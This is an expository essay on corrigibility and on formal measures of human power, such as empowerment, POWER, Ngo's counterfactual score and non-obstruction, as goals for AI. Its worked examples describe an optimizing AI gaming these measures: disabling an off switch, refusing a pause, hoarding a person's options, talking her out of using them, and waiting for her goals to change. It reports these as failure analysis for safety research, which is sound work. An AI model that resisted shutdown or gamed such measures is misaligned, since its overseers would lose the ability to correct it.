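# Counterfactual measures of human power as goals for corrigible AI, and how they can be gamed

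## Corrigibility, human power and interventions

Many AI safety researchers want advanced AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that the systems let people correct, redirect or shut them down, and do not work against it. One proposal is to give the AI the goal of keeping people powerful. A person's power here means roughly how well they would do across a range of goals they might have had. The proposal is attractive because a powerful person can, among other things, switch off a machine. But an AI can score very well on such a measure while doing nothing for the people who actually exist.

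### Why an ordinary goal resists correction

The idea of corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators see as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives to resist. *Corrigibility* sets out at least four requirements for such a system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agents it builds must be corrigible too.

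Programmers can easily correct a simple machine by stopping it and changing whatever they like. Correction becomes harder when a system is capable enough to take it into account. Suppose that a sorting machine maximizes a utility function U (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome), and that U counts parcels sorted. The machine predicts that it will sort 1,000 parcels today if left alone. Its programmers have noticed that it crushes fragile parcels, and they want to replace U with a better function, U\*, under which it would work more gently and sort 600. Because the machine currently maximizes U, it ranks its options by U, and the correction would mean 400 fewer parcels. If blocking the correction took only enough time to sort 50 parcels, the machine would sort 950, so it would rank blocking above being corrected.

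This calculation doesn't depend on a fear of death or a desire to dominate. It also doesn't help if the machine knows that its programmers meant to give it U\*, because U depends only on the number of parcels. Shutdown scores even lower, since it yields zero parcels. Soares and colleagues concluded that almost any utility function gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and this conclusion has held up well. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still described the literature as lacking any specification of a goal that was both corrigible and competitive with non-corrigible goals, then proposed its own construction.

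Soares and colleagues considered two repairs and rejected both. The first is to add penalties for behavior such as deception or blocking the off switch. But the machine in the example still gains if its programmers believe that it already has U\*, so a penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the penalty doesn't count as deception. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. The second repair is to leave the AI uncertain about its goal, in the hope that it will then listen to people. They imagined an AI that must maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans and has to find out what produces it. Such an AI would have a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. They wanted a system that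 never has an incentive to resist.

To make the problem precise, they shrank it to a shutdown button. The AI acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. The programmers have a normal goal for the AI, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt at saying what they want. They then need an overall utility function that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the AI an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
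2. It gives the AI no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the AI no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It gives the AI an incentive to build subordinate or successor agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the AI pursues the normal goal.

The last condition makes the list hard to satisfy, because a machine that never does anything meets the other four. The paper's own proposal, utility indifference, compensates the AI for being shut down, but it did not meet all five conditions. The list is still a point of reference, and Nayebi (2026) restates it as the definition of corrigibility.

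### Policies, and the ones nobody pictured

An act is something an agent does on one occasion, while a policy is a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet. The difference matters because designers tend to picture acts, such as the AI handing over the report or stopping when told, but an optimizer (any procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective) compares whole policies.

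A library has an automated lending desk. The trustees want the public to have good books for years to come, and they instruct the desk to minimize the number of books lost or damaged. Over a year, careful readers make 100 requests and careless readers make 20. Careful readers lose or damage one in a hundred of the books they borrow, and careless readers one in four. The desk can tell the groups apart and can lend to or refuse each, so it has four possible policies.

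| Policy | Expected books lost or damaged | Loans made |
|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 6 | 120 |
| Lend only to careful readers | 1 | 100 |
| Lend only to careless readers | 5 | 20 |
| Lend to nobody | 0 | 0 |

The trustees intended to lend only to careful readers. The optimizer returns a policy of lending to nobody, which is correct under the objective the trustees wrote. Such a policy is *degenerate*, meaning that it scores at or near the maximum on an objective while defeating the objective's purpose.

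A degenerate policy is easy to spot in a table of four rows. But with twenty kinds of situation and two possible responses to each, there are more than a million policies, too many to read through. Real searches do find unexpected solutions. Soares and colleagues recall an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation.

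A policy also differs from an act because it includes responses to situations that never arise, and an objective can give credit for those responses. Suppose the trustees scored the desk on how it would treat a thousand imaginary readers as well as the real ones. A policy could then earn most of its score from how it would treat the imaginary readers.

### Supposing that someone had wanted something else

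An AI whose goal is for people to be powerful has at least some reason to leave them in control of its off switch, because being able to stop or change a machine is part of being powerful. Correction would then serve the AI's goal instead of obstructing it, which is closer to what Soares and colleagues asked for than any list of penalties.

Measuring a person's power requires asking what would have happened if they had wanted something else, because what they actually get doesn't show how much power they have. For example, someone who wants tea and gets it from a machine that makes only tea is lucky, since the machine couldn't have given her coffee if she had wanted that instead. Causal graphs provide a disciplined way to suppose that a person's goal is different.

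A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Here is a small one:

upbringing → goal → action → outcome ← AI's behavior

Upbringing shapes what a person wants, what she wants shapes what she does, and the outcome depends on what she does together with what the AI does. Behind each variable stands a rule that gives its probabilities once the variables with arrows into it are known. Write u, g, a, b and o for particular values of upbringing, goal, action, AI's behavior and outcome. The probability of a complete story is then the product of the rules:

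P(u, g, a, b, o) = P(u) × P(g | u) × P(a | g) × P(b) × P(o | a, b)

The bar means "given", so P(g | u) is the probability of goal g given upbringing u.

Suppose half the children in a town grow up in doctors' homes and half in musicians' homes. Eight in ten adopt their parents' profession as their goal, and the other two in ten want the other profession. If we *observe* that a young woman from this town wants to be a doctor, that is evidence about her past, and the probability that she grew up in a doctors' home rises from 50 to 80 percent.

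Suppose instead that we *set* her goal to medicine from outside, whatever it would otherwise have been. The usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(goal = medicine). Such an intervention replaces the rule for the goal with the bare statement that the goal is medicine, and leaves every other rule as it was. On the diagram, it cuts the arrow from upbringing to goal. In the formula, the factor P(g | u) disappears:

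P(u, a, b, o | do(goal = g)) = P(u) × P(a | g) × P(b) × P(o | a, b)

The probability that she grew up in a doctors' home stays at 50 percent, because once we set her goal to medicine, that goal is no longer evidence about her upbringing. An intervention can change only variables further along the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill whose knob is turned to high. Intervening to set the flame to low changes how well the meat cooks, but the knob stays on high and the gas still flows at full strength. Likewise, a musicians' daughter whose goal we set to medicine keeps her musical childhood, and anything an AI had learned about her before the intervention stays the same.

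"Intervention" has two meanings in this subject. The "corrective intervention" of the 2015 definition is something people do to an AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention in the causal sense has no essential connection with human action. For example, do(goal = medicine) makes sense even if nobody can change the young woman's goal. Some philosophers treat a causal intervention as a minor miracle that changes one variable, after which the rest of the world continues from there.

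### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

Observing a person's goal also differs from setting it by intervention. The difference is easier to see if we add an arrow to the graph from upbringing to outcome, to represent the skills children pick up at home. Suppose that the AI's behavior is fixed, and that a person who pursues medicine succeeds with probability 0.6 if she grew up among doctors and 0.3 if she grew up among musicians. If we observe that someone wants to be a doctor, her chance of success is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. If we take a person about whom we know nothing and set her goal to medicine, her chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The second chance is lower because she is less likely to have grown up in a home that prepared her for medicine.

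A counterfactual in the strict sense is a question about what would have happened, given what did happen. Suppose we know that a particular woman wants to be a musician, and we ask how she would have fared had she wanted medicine. Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps. First, we update on the fact that she wants music, which means the probability that she comes from a doctors' home is only 20 percent. Next, we cut the arrow and set her goal to medicine. Finally, we work out the consequences, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. We cut the arrow as before, but here we first use what we know of the actual world.

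The order of intervening and observing can matter a great deal. Suppose doctors intervene to give a patient a drug, and she does not recover. The probability that she recovered, given the treatment and what we saw, is trivially zero. Suppose instead we know only that a patient did not recover, and ask whether she would have recovered with the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this question has no trivial answer. Her failure to recover makes it less likely that she had the drug and more likely that her immune system is weak, and we have to consider both to answer well.

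Writers on AI and human power use "counterfactual" loosely, for both kinds of question. Their "counterfactual power" usually measures how well a person would achieve goals imposed by intervention, averaged over a fixed list of possible goals. The loose usage does little harm as long as readers remember that 0.45 and 0.36 are answers to different questions about the same career.

Researchers are still trying to turn human power into an objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes the task as designing a function that represents long-term aggregate human power and a robot policy that tends to steer the world toward states where that function is larger. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, expect systems that manage human power in this way to be corrigible. They also list as a possible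 side effect that such a system may sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused, if refusing would increase aggregate human power. A system that refuses to be paused is not corrigible under the 2015 definition, whatever its reason for refusing.

Can anyone write "keep humans powerful" as an objective whose best policy is corrigible? Even if a corrigible policy scores well, an optimizer will choose any degenerate policy that scores better.

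## Measuring power by the goals a person might have had

A simple way to measure power is to count options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) did this for organisms and robots in *Keep Your Options Open*. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more chances to move somewhere promising, much as money gives a person more opportunities. They wanted one quantity that covered all such cases without referring to the organism's goals, and they called it empowerment.

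### Empowerment and POWER

Empowerment rests on mutual information, which is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the agent's actions and what its sensors register afterwards. In the notation of *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on such measures, an agent's empowerment over n steps is

E = max over p(a) of I(S at time t+n; A from time t to time t+n−1)

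S is the sensor reading, A is the sequence of n actions, and p(a) is a way of choosing those actions at random. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors.

Suppose a woman has four buttons, and each lights a different lamp. If she presses one at random, the lamp shows which of four equally likely buttons she pressed, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, she can produce only three distinct results, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the lamps light up at random whatever she presses, her empowerment is zero. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can bring about and tell apart.

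The random pressing is only a way to measure empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignore what the agent does, which they compare to taking out its controller and studying the empty shell. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, also notes that an empowerment-driven agent does not act on the distribution that attains the maximum. So a woman who never touches her four buttons still has 2 bits of empowerment.

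Goals enter the picture with Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to prove that optimal agents tend to gather power, so they needed a formula for it. Their world consists of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and a goal is a reward function R that gives each state a number. The optimal value V\*(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent collects from state s onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. They average this value over a distribution D of reward functions:

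POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R in D of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the reward of every state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The ranking depends on the reward distribution D, as they acknowledge. For example, a distribution that rewards only the state with no exit gives that state the highest POWER.

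### Why an AI would never open the vault

Both measures describe an agent's own situation, but a designer can also apply them to someone else's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* cites earlier proposals to have AI systems maximize a human user's empowerment.

Suppose such an AI guards a vault with enough money to fund any one of ten projects, and the vault's owner has a button for each. While the vault is shut, she can choose among ten outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Once she has spent the money, only one outcome is left, so her empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. If the AI adds up her empowerment at the end of each year for ten years, never opening the vault scores 33 bits, opening it after five years scores 17, and opening it at once scores zero.

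POWER gives the same ranking. Suppose each project has a random reward between 0 and 1 once funded, and the shut vault has none. With the vault shut, her POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91, because she could pick the best of ten. With the money spent, it is 0.5. She may well have funded the project she wanted most, but that doesn't raise her POWER, because the measure averages over rewards that aren't hers. An AI that maximizes either quantity will therefore hoard, keeping people's options or resources intact by never letting people use them.

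This calculation scores the shut vault as if the owner could open it, although the AI is going to refuse. If we include the refusals, her ten buttons do nothing and her empowerment is zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines a person's empowerment in this stricter way, with the robot's policy as part of the channel. Under this definition, the AI can't flatly refuse her and still keep her empowerment high. But it could leave the buttons working and talk her out of pressing them every morning. Empowerment depends only on what she could do, so she would keep her 3.3 bits even if the vault never opened.

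An organism that maximizes its own empowerment is in less danger of this. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, a maximizer in a world without chance moves to the state from which it can reach the most future states within a set number of actions. Being in that state is useful to an organism that will soon need food. Klyubin and colleagues meant empowerment to guide behavior when no stronger drive is active, with more specific tasks added on top. An AI whose whole goal is another person's empowerment has no stronger drive that would lead it to give up any of that person's options.

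Counting options also wrongly gives all distinguishable outcomes equal weight. Suppose the AI can give the owner either the vault or a lamp with 1,024 shades, and she doesn't care about shades. The lamp is worth 10 bits and the vault 3.3, so the AI gives her the lamp. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can choose an interface full of irrelevant controls over one that lets the person attain every goal she might have.

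They also examine the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens, which they call goal revelation. This measure takes goals into account, but it can stay high when the wiring is faulty. If someone rewires the vault so that each button funds the next project on the list, an observer can still infer from the funded project which one the owner wanted. Goal revelation stays at 3.3 bits, although she never gets the project she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then simulated random one-step environments designed to exclude both faults. Empowerment, goal revelation and actual goal attainment still agreed on the best state only about half the time.

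### Ngo's definition

The AI researcher Richard Ngo hypothesized that, under some formal definition of empowerment, an AI with the goal of empowering humans would be corrigible. He saw that POWER wouldn't work as the definition, because an AI maximizing it for humans would never let them spend any. Intuitively, someone who can never spend her power doesn't have any, so Ngo looked for a definition that matched this intuition.

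He proposed to define a person's power, relative to a distribution of goals G, as her average ability to achieve her goal if her goal had come from G. His alternative wording uses an intervention that changes her goal to one drawn from G. We can write the result as a score for the AI's policy:

J(policy) = average over g in G of E[g(outcome) | do(goal = g), policy]

Here g(outcome) is how well the outcome meets goal g, and E is the expected value. To compute J, we set the owner's goal from outside to each goal in G in turn. She acts as she would with that goal, the AI follows its policy, and we record how well the outcome meets the goal. We then average the results using the weights in G.

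In the vault example, let G contain ten equally weighted goals, one for each project. A goal scores 1 if its project gets the money and 0 otherwise.

| Policy of the AI | Options left at the end | J |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the vault | 3.3 bits | 0 |
| Fund project 3, whatever the owner asks for | 0 bits | 0.1 |
| Fund the project after the one she asks for | 0 bits | 0 |
| Fund the project she asks for | 0 bits | 1 |

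Hoarding now scores nothing, because no goal in G is achieved while the money stays in the vault. Rewiring the buttons also scores nothing, and a lamp with 1,024 shades would add nothing, since no goal in G concerns lamps. The highest-scoring policy is the one a sensible designer would have wanted.

Whether this policy is also corrigible depends on what else G contains. Suppose we add the goal that the AI be switched off, which the AI satisfies completely if it lets the owner switch it off and fails if it disables the switch. Suppose also that one time in twenty when she wants a project, somebody hits the switch by accident and no project gets funded. If the switch-off goal has weight w, leaving the switch alone scores 0.95 × (1 − w) + w, while disabling it scores 1 − w. Leaving it alone is better only if w is more than about 4.8 percent. With a weight of 1 percent, the AI disables the switch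 and scores 0.99 instead of 0.95.

Ngo expected something like this. He wrote that an AI maximizing human power would have to balance letting people pursue their goals against stopping them from doing self-destructive things, and that the balance would depend on G. He hoped the effect of G would be small, especially if the AI did something milder than maximizing. He suggested a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few percent of its options, or an AI that optimizes under pessimistic assumptions. In the example above, however, a modest change in one weight determines whether the off switch works. Pessimism might help there if it made the AI allow for its own mistakes, because then people with ordinary goals would also need the switch.

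Readers of Ngo's proposal objected that it overlooks competence. Suppose an AI gives someone a control panel for the whole universe. She could in principle do anything with it, but nearly every combination of buttons she is likely to press produces paperclips. Ngo replied that this didn't worry him much, since any model of a rational agent has to allow for limited intelligence. That reply works for J if we calculate what the person would actually do with each goal, but not for empowerment or the standard form of POWER, which depend on what a perfect operator could do with the panel. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes an explicit model of human behavior to address this problem.

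Ngo was more worried about the hypothetical cases. A human who values paperclips instead of love is strange to imagine, and it is unclear what an AI would be doing in such a world. He also saw that a literal intervention gives the AI a reason to wait until people's goals suddenly change before helping. He still thought the approach was promising, because modeling someone as an agent means being able to imagine her pursuing some other goal.

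### Why certainty doesn't end the AI's deference

The main theoretical appeal of Ngo's definition is that it seems to avoid a problem with AIs that defer because they are unsure what people want. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that this uncertainty would be enough, and the article *updated deference* explains why. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument in response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, whose approach to AI safety the institute believed would fail.

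Suppose the AI at the vault aims to give the owner what she truly wants. It thinks each of the ten projects is equally likely to be the right one, and it believes she knows which one is. If it picks a project now, it has one chance in ten of being right, so it expects a score of 0.1. If it hands everything over to her, she will choose the right project but manage the money less well than the AI would, for a score of 0.8. Deferring is therefore better than picking now, but the AI could score 1 by keeping control, watching her until it has worked out what she wants, and then funding that project itself. Once it knows what she wants, it has nothing more to learn from her and no reason to defer, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

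An AI can become incorrigible before it has learned a person's goal. If it can foresee that it will know her goal by next month and will then pursue it better than she would, it already has a reason not to let her shut it down today.

This matters mainly because the AI may learn the wrong thing. It can only learn the answer to the question its designers gave it, and that may be the wrong question. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that studies people to find out which drugs satisfy them best.

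The obvious repair is to make the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people, but this would also remove its reason to defer to them. An AI that expects to learn nothing more about the goal maximizes the average of the candidate goals, which is itself a fixed goal. *updated deference* gives the example of an AI that can't tell whether it should make paperclips or staples. It would probably do best by filling half the universe with each, and people are unlikely to do as well by that standard if it defers to them. To expect people to serve the true goal better than it could, the AI has to believe that their behavior reveals that goal, in which case it can learn the goal by watching them.

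J avoids this problem because G is a fixed set of weights for how much each goal counts in the score, not a belief that observations can change. Suppose the AI at the vault becomes certain that the owner wants project 3. The uncertain AI described above would now fund project 3 whatever she said. An AI that maximizes J would still leave the choice to her, because it compares whole policies, and "fund the project she asks for" still scores 1, while "fund project 3, whatever she asks for" still scores 0.1.

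This is a real advantage, but J limits how much the owner's actual goal counts. The uncertain AI's calculation gradually gives that goal full weight, while J never gives it more than its weight in G, which is one tenth here. If she wants an eleventh project that the designers didn't think of, J gives her actual goal no weight. "Fund whatever she asks for" and "fund whatever she asks for, provided that it is on the list" both score 1, so J gives the AI no reason to prefer the first policy, which would help her.

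### Leaving people no worse off

Turner has proposed a related idea, which he calls non-obstruction. It concerns a set S of goals that a person might have. For a goal P in S, let V(P, on) be how well P would fare if she switched the AI on and then acted as someone with goal P would act. Let V(P, off) be how well it would fare if she left the AI off and did her best without it. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

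V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every P in S

An AI that always makes pancakes obstructs anyone who would have preferred donuts and could have had them with the AI off.

Non-obstruction requires that an AI not reduce a person's chance of achieving any goal in S, whereas J averages over the goals. Suppose that the owner of the vault, working alone, would have a 0.6 chance of success with each of ten equally weighted projects. An AI that does nothing is non-obstructive and has a J of 0.6. Another AI guarantees success with nine of the projects but cuts her chance with the tenth to 0.5, so its J is 0.95. A designer who maximizes J will choose the second AI, even though it violates non-obstruction. Still, an AI that doesn't reduce her chance of achieving any goal in S can't lower the average, however the goals are weighted.

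Turner used non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigibility. He argued that we don't know our own goals well enough to write them down, so we should want an AI that is good for us, or at least harmless, across many goals that might turn out to be ours. Being able to correct the AI is a means to that end. He pointed out that this ability guarantees little by itself. An AI that hurts one random person every day but otherwise lets anyone shut it off is corrigible. An AI can also be non-obstructive without being correctable, for example if it hides somewhere, replaces the little energy it uses and later destroys itself.

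Critics objected to the comparison with the AI being off. One pointed out that people whose AI fails to start will probably reboot it or switch on a similar one, so the "off" case would still include a running AI. Turner answered that the comparison should be read reasonably, as asking what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited time, such as a month.

A more serious criticism was that people may do something foolish when the AI is off. Suppose that without the AI we would rush to turn the world into a paradise for lovers of 1980s hairstyles, mistaking this for what we wanted. That goal would then do extremely well with the AI off, and a non-obstructive AI is not allowed to let it do worse. The AI would have to reject a plan that lowered this goal's score by 1 point and raised every other goal's by 10, and accept a plan that raised this goal's score by 1 point and did nothing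 for the others. It might even have to make our mistake permanent before we noticed it. The critic and Turner agreed that this was a problem. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, so that each goal would need to do only, say, 98 percent as well as it could have with the AI off. The critic accepted that this would deal with the likely cases.

The same critic objected that the definition relies on a prediction of how people would act on each goal. If the prediction overestimates our competence, the AI can satisfy the inequality by leading us into a situation that only a very competent person could handle, and our failure would count as our own fault. Turner replied that he offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about the benefits of corrigibility, not as a constraint for an AI to optimize under. That is a fair defense of his purpose, but it doesn't help Ngo's proposal, in which an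 AI does optimize the measure and would have a strong incentive to exploit such an overestimate.

### How far people can change the AI

Turner has also suggested a way to quantify correction itself. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* adapts the formula for empowerment by replacing the agent's actions with the human's policy and the later sensor reading with the AI's later policy:

max over p(human policies) of I(human policy at time t; AI policy at time n)

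with n later than t, and with the current state and the AI's current policy taken as known. The result is the number of bits of control that a person has over how the AI will behave. If a terminal lets her install any of eight programs, she has 3 bits. If the AI disables the terminal, she has none. A robot that copies her every movement also scores zero, because its policy is to copy her and she can't change that.

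The measure has the same faults as empowerment, several of which Turner listed. An AI can get the maximum score even if it installs the opposite of whatever program a person asks for, or kills her just before making the change she requested. Turner concluded that the measure captures part of what people mean by corrigibility but is definitely unsafe for a smart AI to optimize.

Commenters found more ways to game it. An AI could let people rewrite its responses to situations that will never arise and keep everything else fixed. It could also allow changes only on terms nobody would accept, such as entering a torture chamber first, because the maximum includes human policies that no human would follow. Turner had noted that the first trick fails if people can install any policy, but that doesn't address the second.

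Another commenter observed that bad policies probably far outnumber good ones. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good policies for the AI and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the good ones counts as about 100 bits, and a free choice among the bad ones as about 166. By this measure, an AI that lets people choose only among bad policies is more corrigible than one that lets them choose only among good ones.

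Another complaint was that Turner's toy example has a built-in list of which moves count as manipulation, so a real AI could use any trick the designers left off the list. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews later attempts to distinguish manipulation from good advice and finds the problem still unsolved.

Turner replied that the criticisms were good but missed his purpose, and in December 2021 he added a note saying he was proposing a measurement, not a solution. The commenter who had counted good and bad policies suggested giving more weight to the changes that people might want. The measure would then depend on a list of possible human wishes, much as Ngo's depends on G.

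## The policy of waiting until the human's goals change

Ngo saw a flaw in his own definition. If a literal intervention changes a person's goal, he wrote, the AI's best policy is something like waiting until her goals "suddenly and inexplicably change" and then optimizing hard for the new goal. But the intervention is only a device for calculating a score. The actual person's goals may never change like that, so an AI that follows this policy could leave her waiting indefinitely.

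The problem doesn't arise in the vault example if we set the owner's goal before she has asked for anything. The imposed goal is then already in place when the AI first meets her, and funding whatever she asks for scores 1. In practice, an AI may have known its owner for some time. Suppose she has wanted project 3 for years and has said so every day. An intervention doesn't change anything that happened before it, so in nine of the ten hypothetical cases, the AI sees her suddenly want a different project.

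Ngo stated the objection in a single sentence. It rests on four premises:

1. Only worlds with an imposed goal count toward the score.
2. The AI can see that the person's behavior has changed.
3. Her actual goal has little weight in G.
4. Helping her now uses up something that the AI will need after the change.

### Ten projects and one grant

Ngo gave no numbers, so the following example is not his. Each of the ten projects needs all the money in the vault, so the AI can fund only one. The ten goals in G have equal weight, and one of them is project 3, which the owner actually wants. The AI knows that every hypothetical case imposes its goal tomorrow morning.

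| Policy of the AI | J with ten goals | J with a million goals | What the actual owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund project 3 today | 0.1 | 0.000001 | Project 3, today |
| Wait until tomorrow, then fund whatever she wants | 1 | 1 | Project 3, tomorrow |
| Fund a project only if her wishes visibly change | 0.9 | 0.999999 | Nothing |

Waiting a day succeeds whichever goal is imposed, while funding project 3 today succeeds only if that goal is project 3. Waiting also does the actual owner little harm, since she still wants project 3 tomorrow and the AI funds it then.

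The AI helps her tomorrow because one of the ten hypothetical cases imposes the goal she already had. The AI can't tell this case apart from reality, so a policy that serves her in that case also serves her in reality.

This protects her only as much as that one case matters to the score. An AI that ignores her unless her wishes change loses 0.1 if there are ten goals, but only a millionth if there are a million. An exact maximizer would still avoid the loss, but an approximate one could easily miss it. Suppose the AI estimates each policy's score from a random sample of 10,000 of the million goals. The sample has about a 1 percent chance of including project 3. If it doesn't, ignoring the owner and serving her tomorrow both get a perfect score. Ngo's suggestion of a quantilizer doesn't help, because both policies may well be among the top few percent from which it picks.

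Small losses on other projects could also outweigh the project she wants. If staying ready to fund project 3 made every other project go worse by two parts in a million, the AI would score higher by giving up on project 3 altogether. And if she wants something that isn't in G, every hypothetical case involves a visible change, so J doesn't depend on what the AI does when no change appears.

If an exact maximizer knows when the human's goals will change, it only delays its help. It will neglect her permanently only if her actual goal has negligible weight or the date of the change remains indefinite.

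### Removing the premises one at a time

Suppose half the score comes from J and the other half from how well the owner does with no intervention. Then a policy of ignoring her unless her wishes change scores at most 0.5, however many goals G contains. Funding project 3 today scores 0.55, and waiting until tomorrow still scores 1, so the new score penalizes neglect but not a day's delay.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which Ngo co-wrote, uses an objective of this form for a different purpose, to stop AI agents from doing unnecessary damage while they complete a task. The agent receives the ordinary reward for its current task, plus an extra reward for how well it could carry out a random future task from its current state. The extra reward gives the agent a reason to keep its options open, and is as large as it can be while still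 letting the agent complete its current task.

It's harder to do the same for human power. Krakovna and colleagues could count the current task because a designer had written down its reward. Nobody has written down what the vault's owner wants, so someone has to find that out before the real case can be scored. Hypothetical cases don't have this problem because we impose the goal ourselves. The more weight the real case gets, the more the AI resembles one that pursues its best guess about her goal, and such an AI has the problem of fully updated deference.

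**Hiding the change.** An AI can't wait for the human's goals to change if it can't detect the change. Work on causal games, which are causal graphs that include agents' decisions, defines what it means for an agent not to know about an intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents choose their policies, which they can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards, which they can't.

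*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that goes right gets it 70 percent of the time. If someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a mouse that doesn't know about the change still goes right and gets the cheese only 30 percent of the time, while a mouse that knows goes left and gets it 70 percent of the time.

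To measure the owner's power, we need her to know about her new goal, since otherwise she would keep asking for project 3, but we would like the AI not to know. Earlier work assumed that either every agent sees an intervention before choosing a policy or none does, according to *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024). The paper extends the theory to interventions that only some agents see, so the combination we want is at least mathematically coherent.

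If the owner asks for project 7 after years of asking for project 3, the AI can respond to the change even if nobody tells it about the intervention. An AI that maximizes J also chooses its policy by comparing scores across all the interventions, so its choice already takes them into account. This problem comes from using J as the goal, because if engineers used J only to measure a finished AI, nobody would have selected that AI's policy for its skill at waiting. To hide the change from an AI that maximizes J, a designer would have to impose the new goal before the AI first observes the person, which is one of the repairs that researchers have considered.

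If the designer gives the owner's actual goal, project 3, half the weight in G, an AI that ignores her unless her wishes change scores only 0.5. Waiting until tomorrow still scores 1 if the delay doesn't lower the score. If a day's delay lowers it by 10 percent, funding project 3 today is better only if project 3's weight exceeds 0.9. But a designer who could put that much weight on the right goal would hardly need a measure that averages over goals. And if the designer is wrong and the owner wants project 7, the AI will fund project 3 before she has a chance to object.

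Suppose the vault refills every night. The AI can now fund project 3 today and whatever the owner wants tomorrow, so it gains nothing by waiting. But it also gains almost nothing by helping today, because a grant to project 3 is no use to someone who will want project 7. If processing the grant has even a small downside, such as using electricity, the AI may still not make it.

Most kinds of help do use something up, whether money, land or a person's own working years. An appendix by Krakovna and colleagues shows how easily scarcity of this kind can make an agent hold back. Their model has two states, and the agent can move from the first to the second but not back. We can think of the first as a full vault and the second as an empty one. At each step, a future task begins with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount. Let F(full) be the weight of future tasks that need a full vault, and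 F(empty) the weight of those that need an empty one. If the agent has no current task, it does better to leave the vault full whenever

F(full) > (1 − γ) × F(empty)

With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the vault full unless the tasks that need an empty vault have at least a hundred times as much weight as those that need a full one. Leaving the vault full sacrifices little because the agent can always empty it one step later.

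### When the date stays open

Suppose now that the imposed goal has a 1 percent chance of arriving each morning, starting tomorrow, until it arrives. The AI knows this chance but not the date, and it notices the arrival only if the owner asks for a different project, which it then funds at once. The AI has to decide how many days to wait for such a request before funding project 3. If it funds project 3 before the imposed goal arrives, the case scores 1 only if that goal turns out to be project 3.

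The table gives J for ten equally weighted goals. In the last column, a project loses 1 percent of its value for each day before the AI funds it.

| Days the AI holds out before funding project 3 | J without discounting | J with a 1 percent daily discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.671 | 0.424 |
| 218 | 0.899 | 0.453 |
| 365 | 0.977 | 0.450 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.448 |
| Forever | 0.900 | 0.448 |

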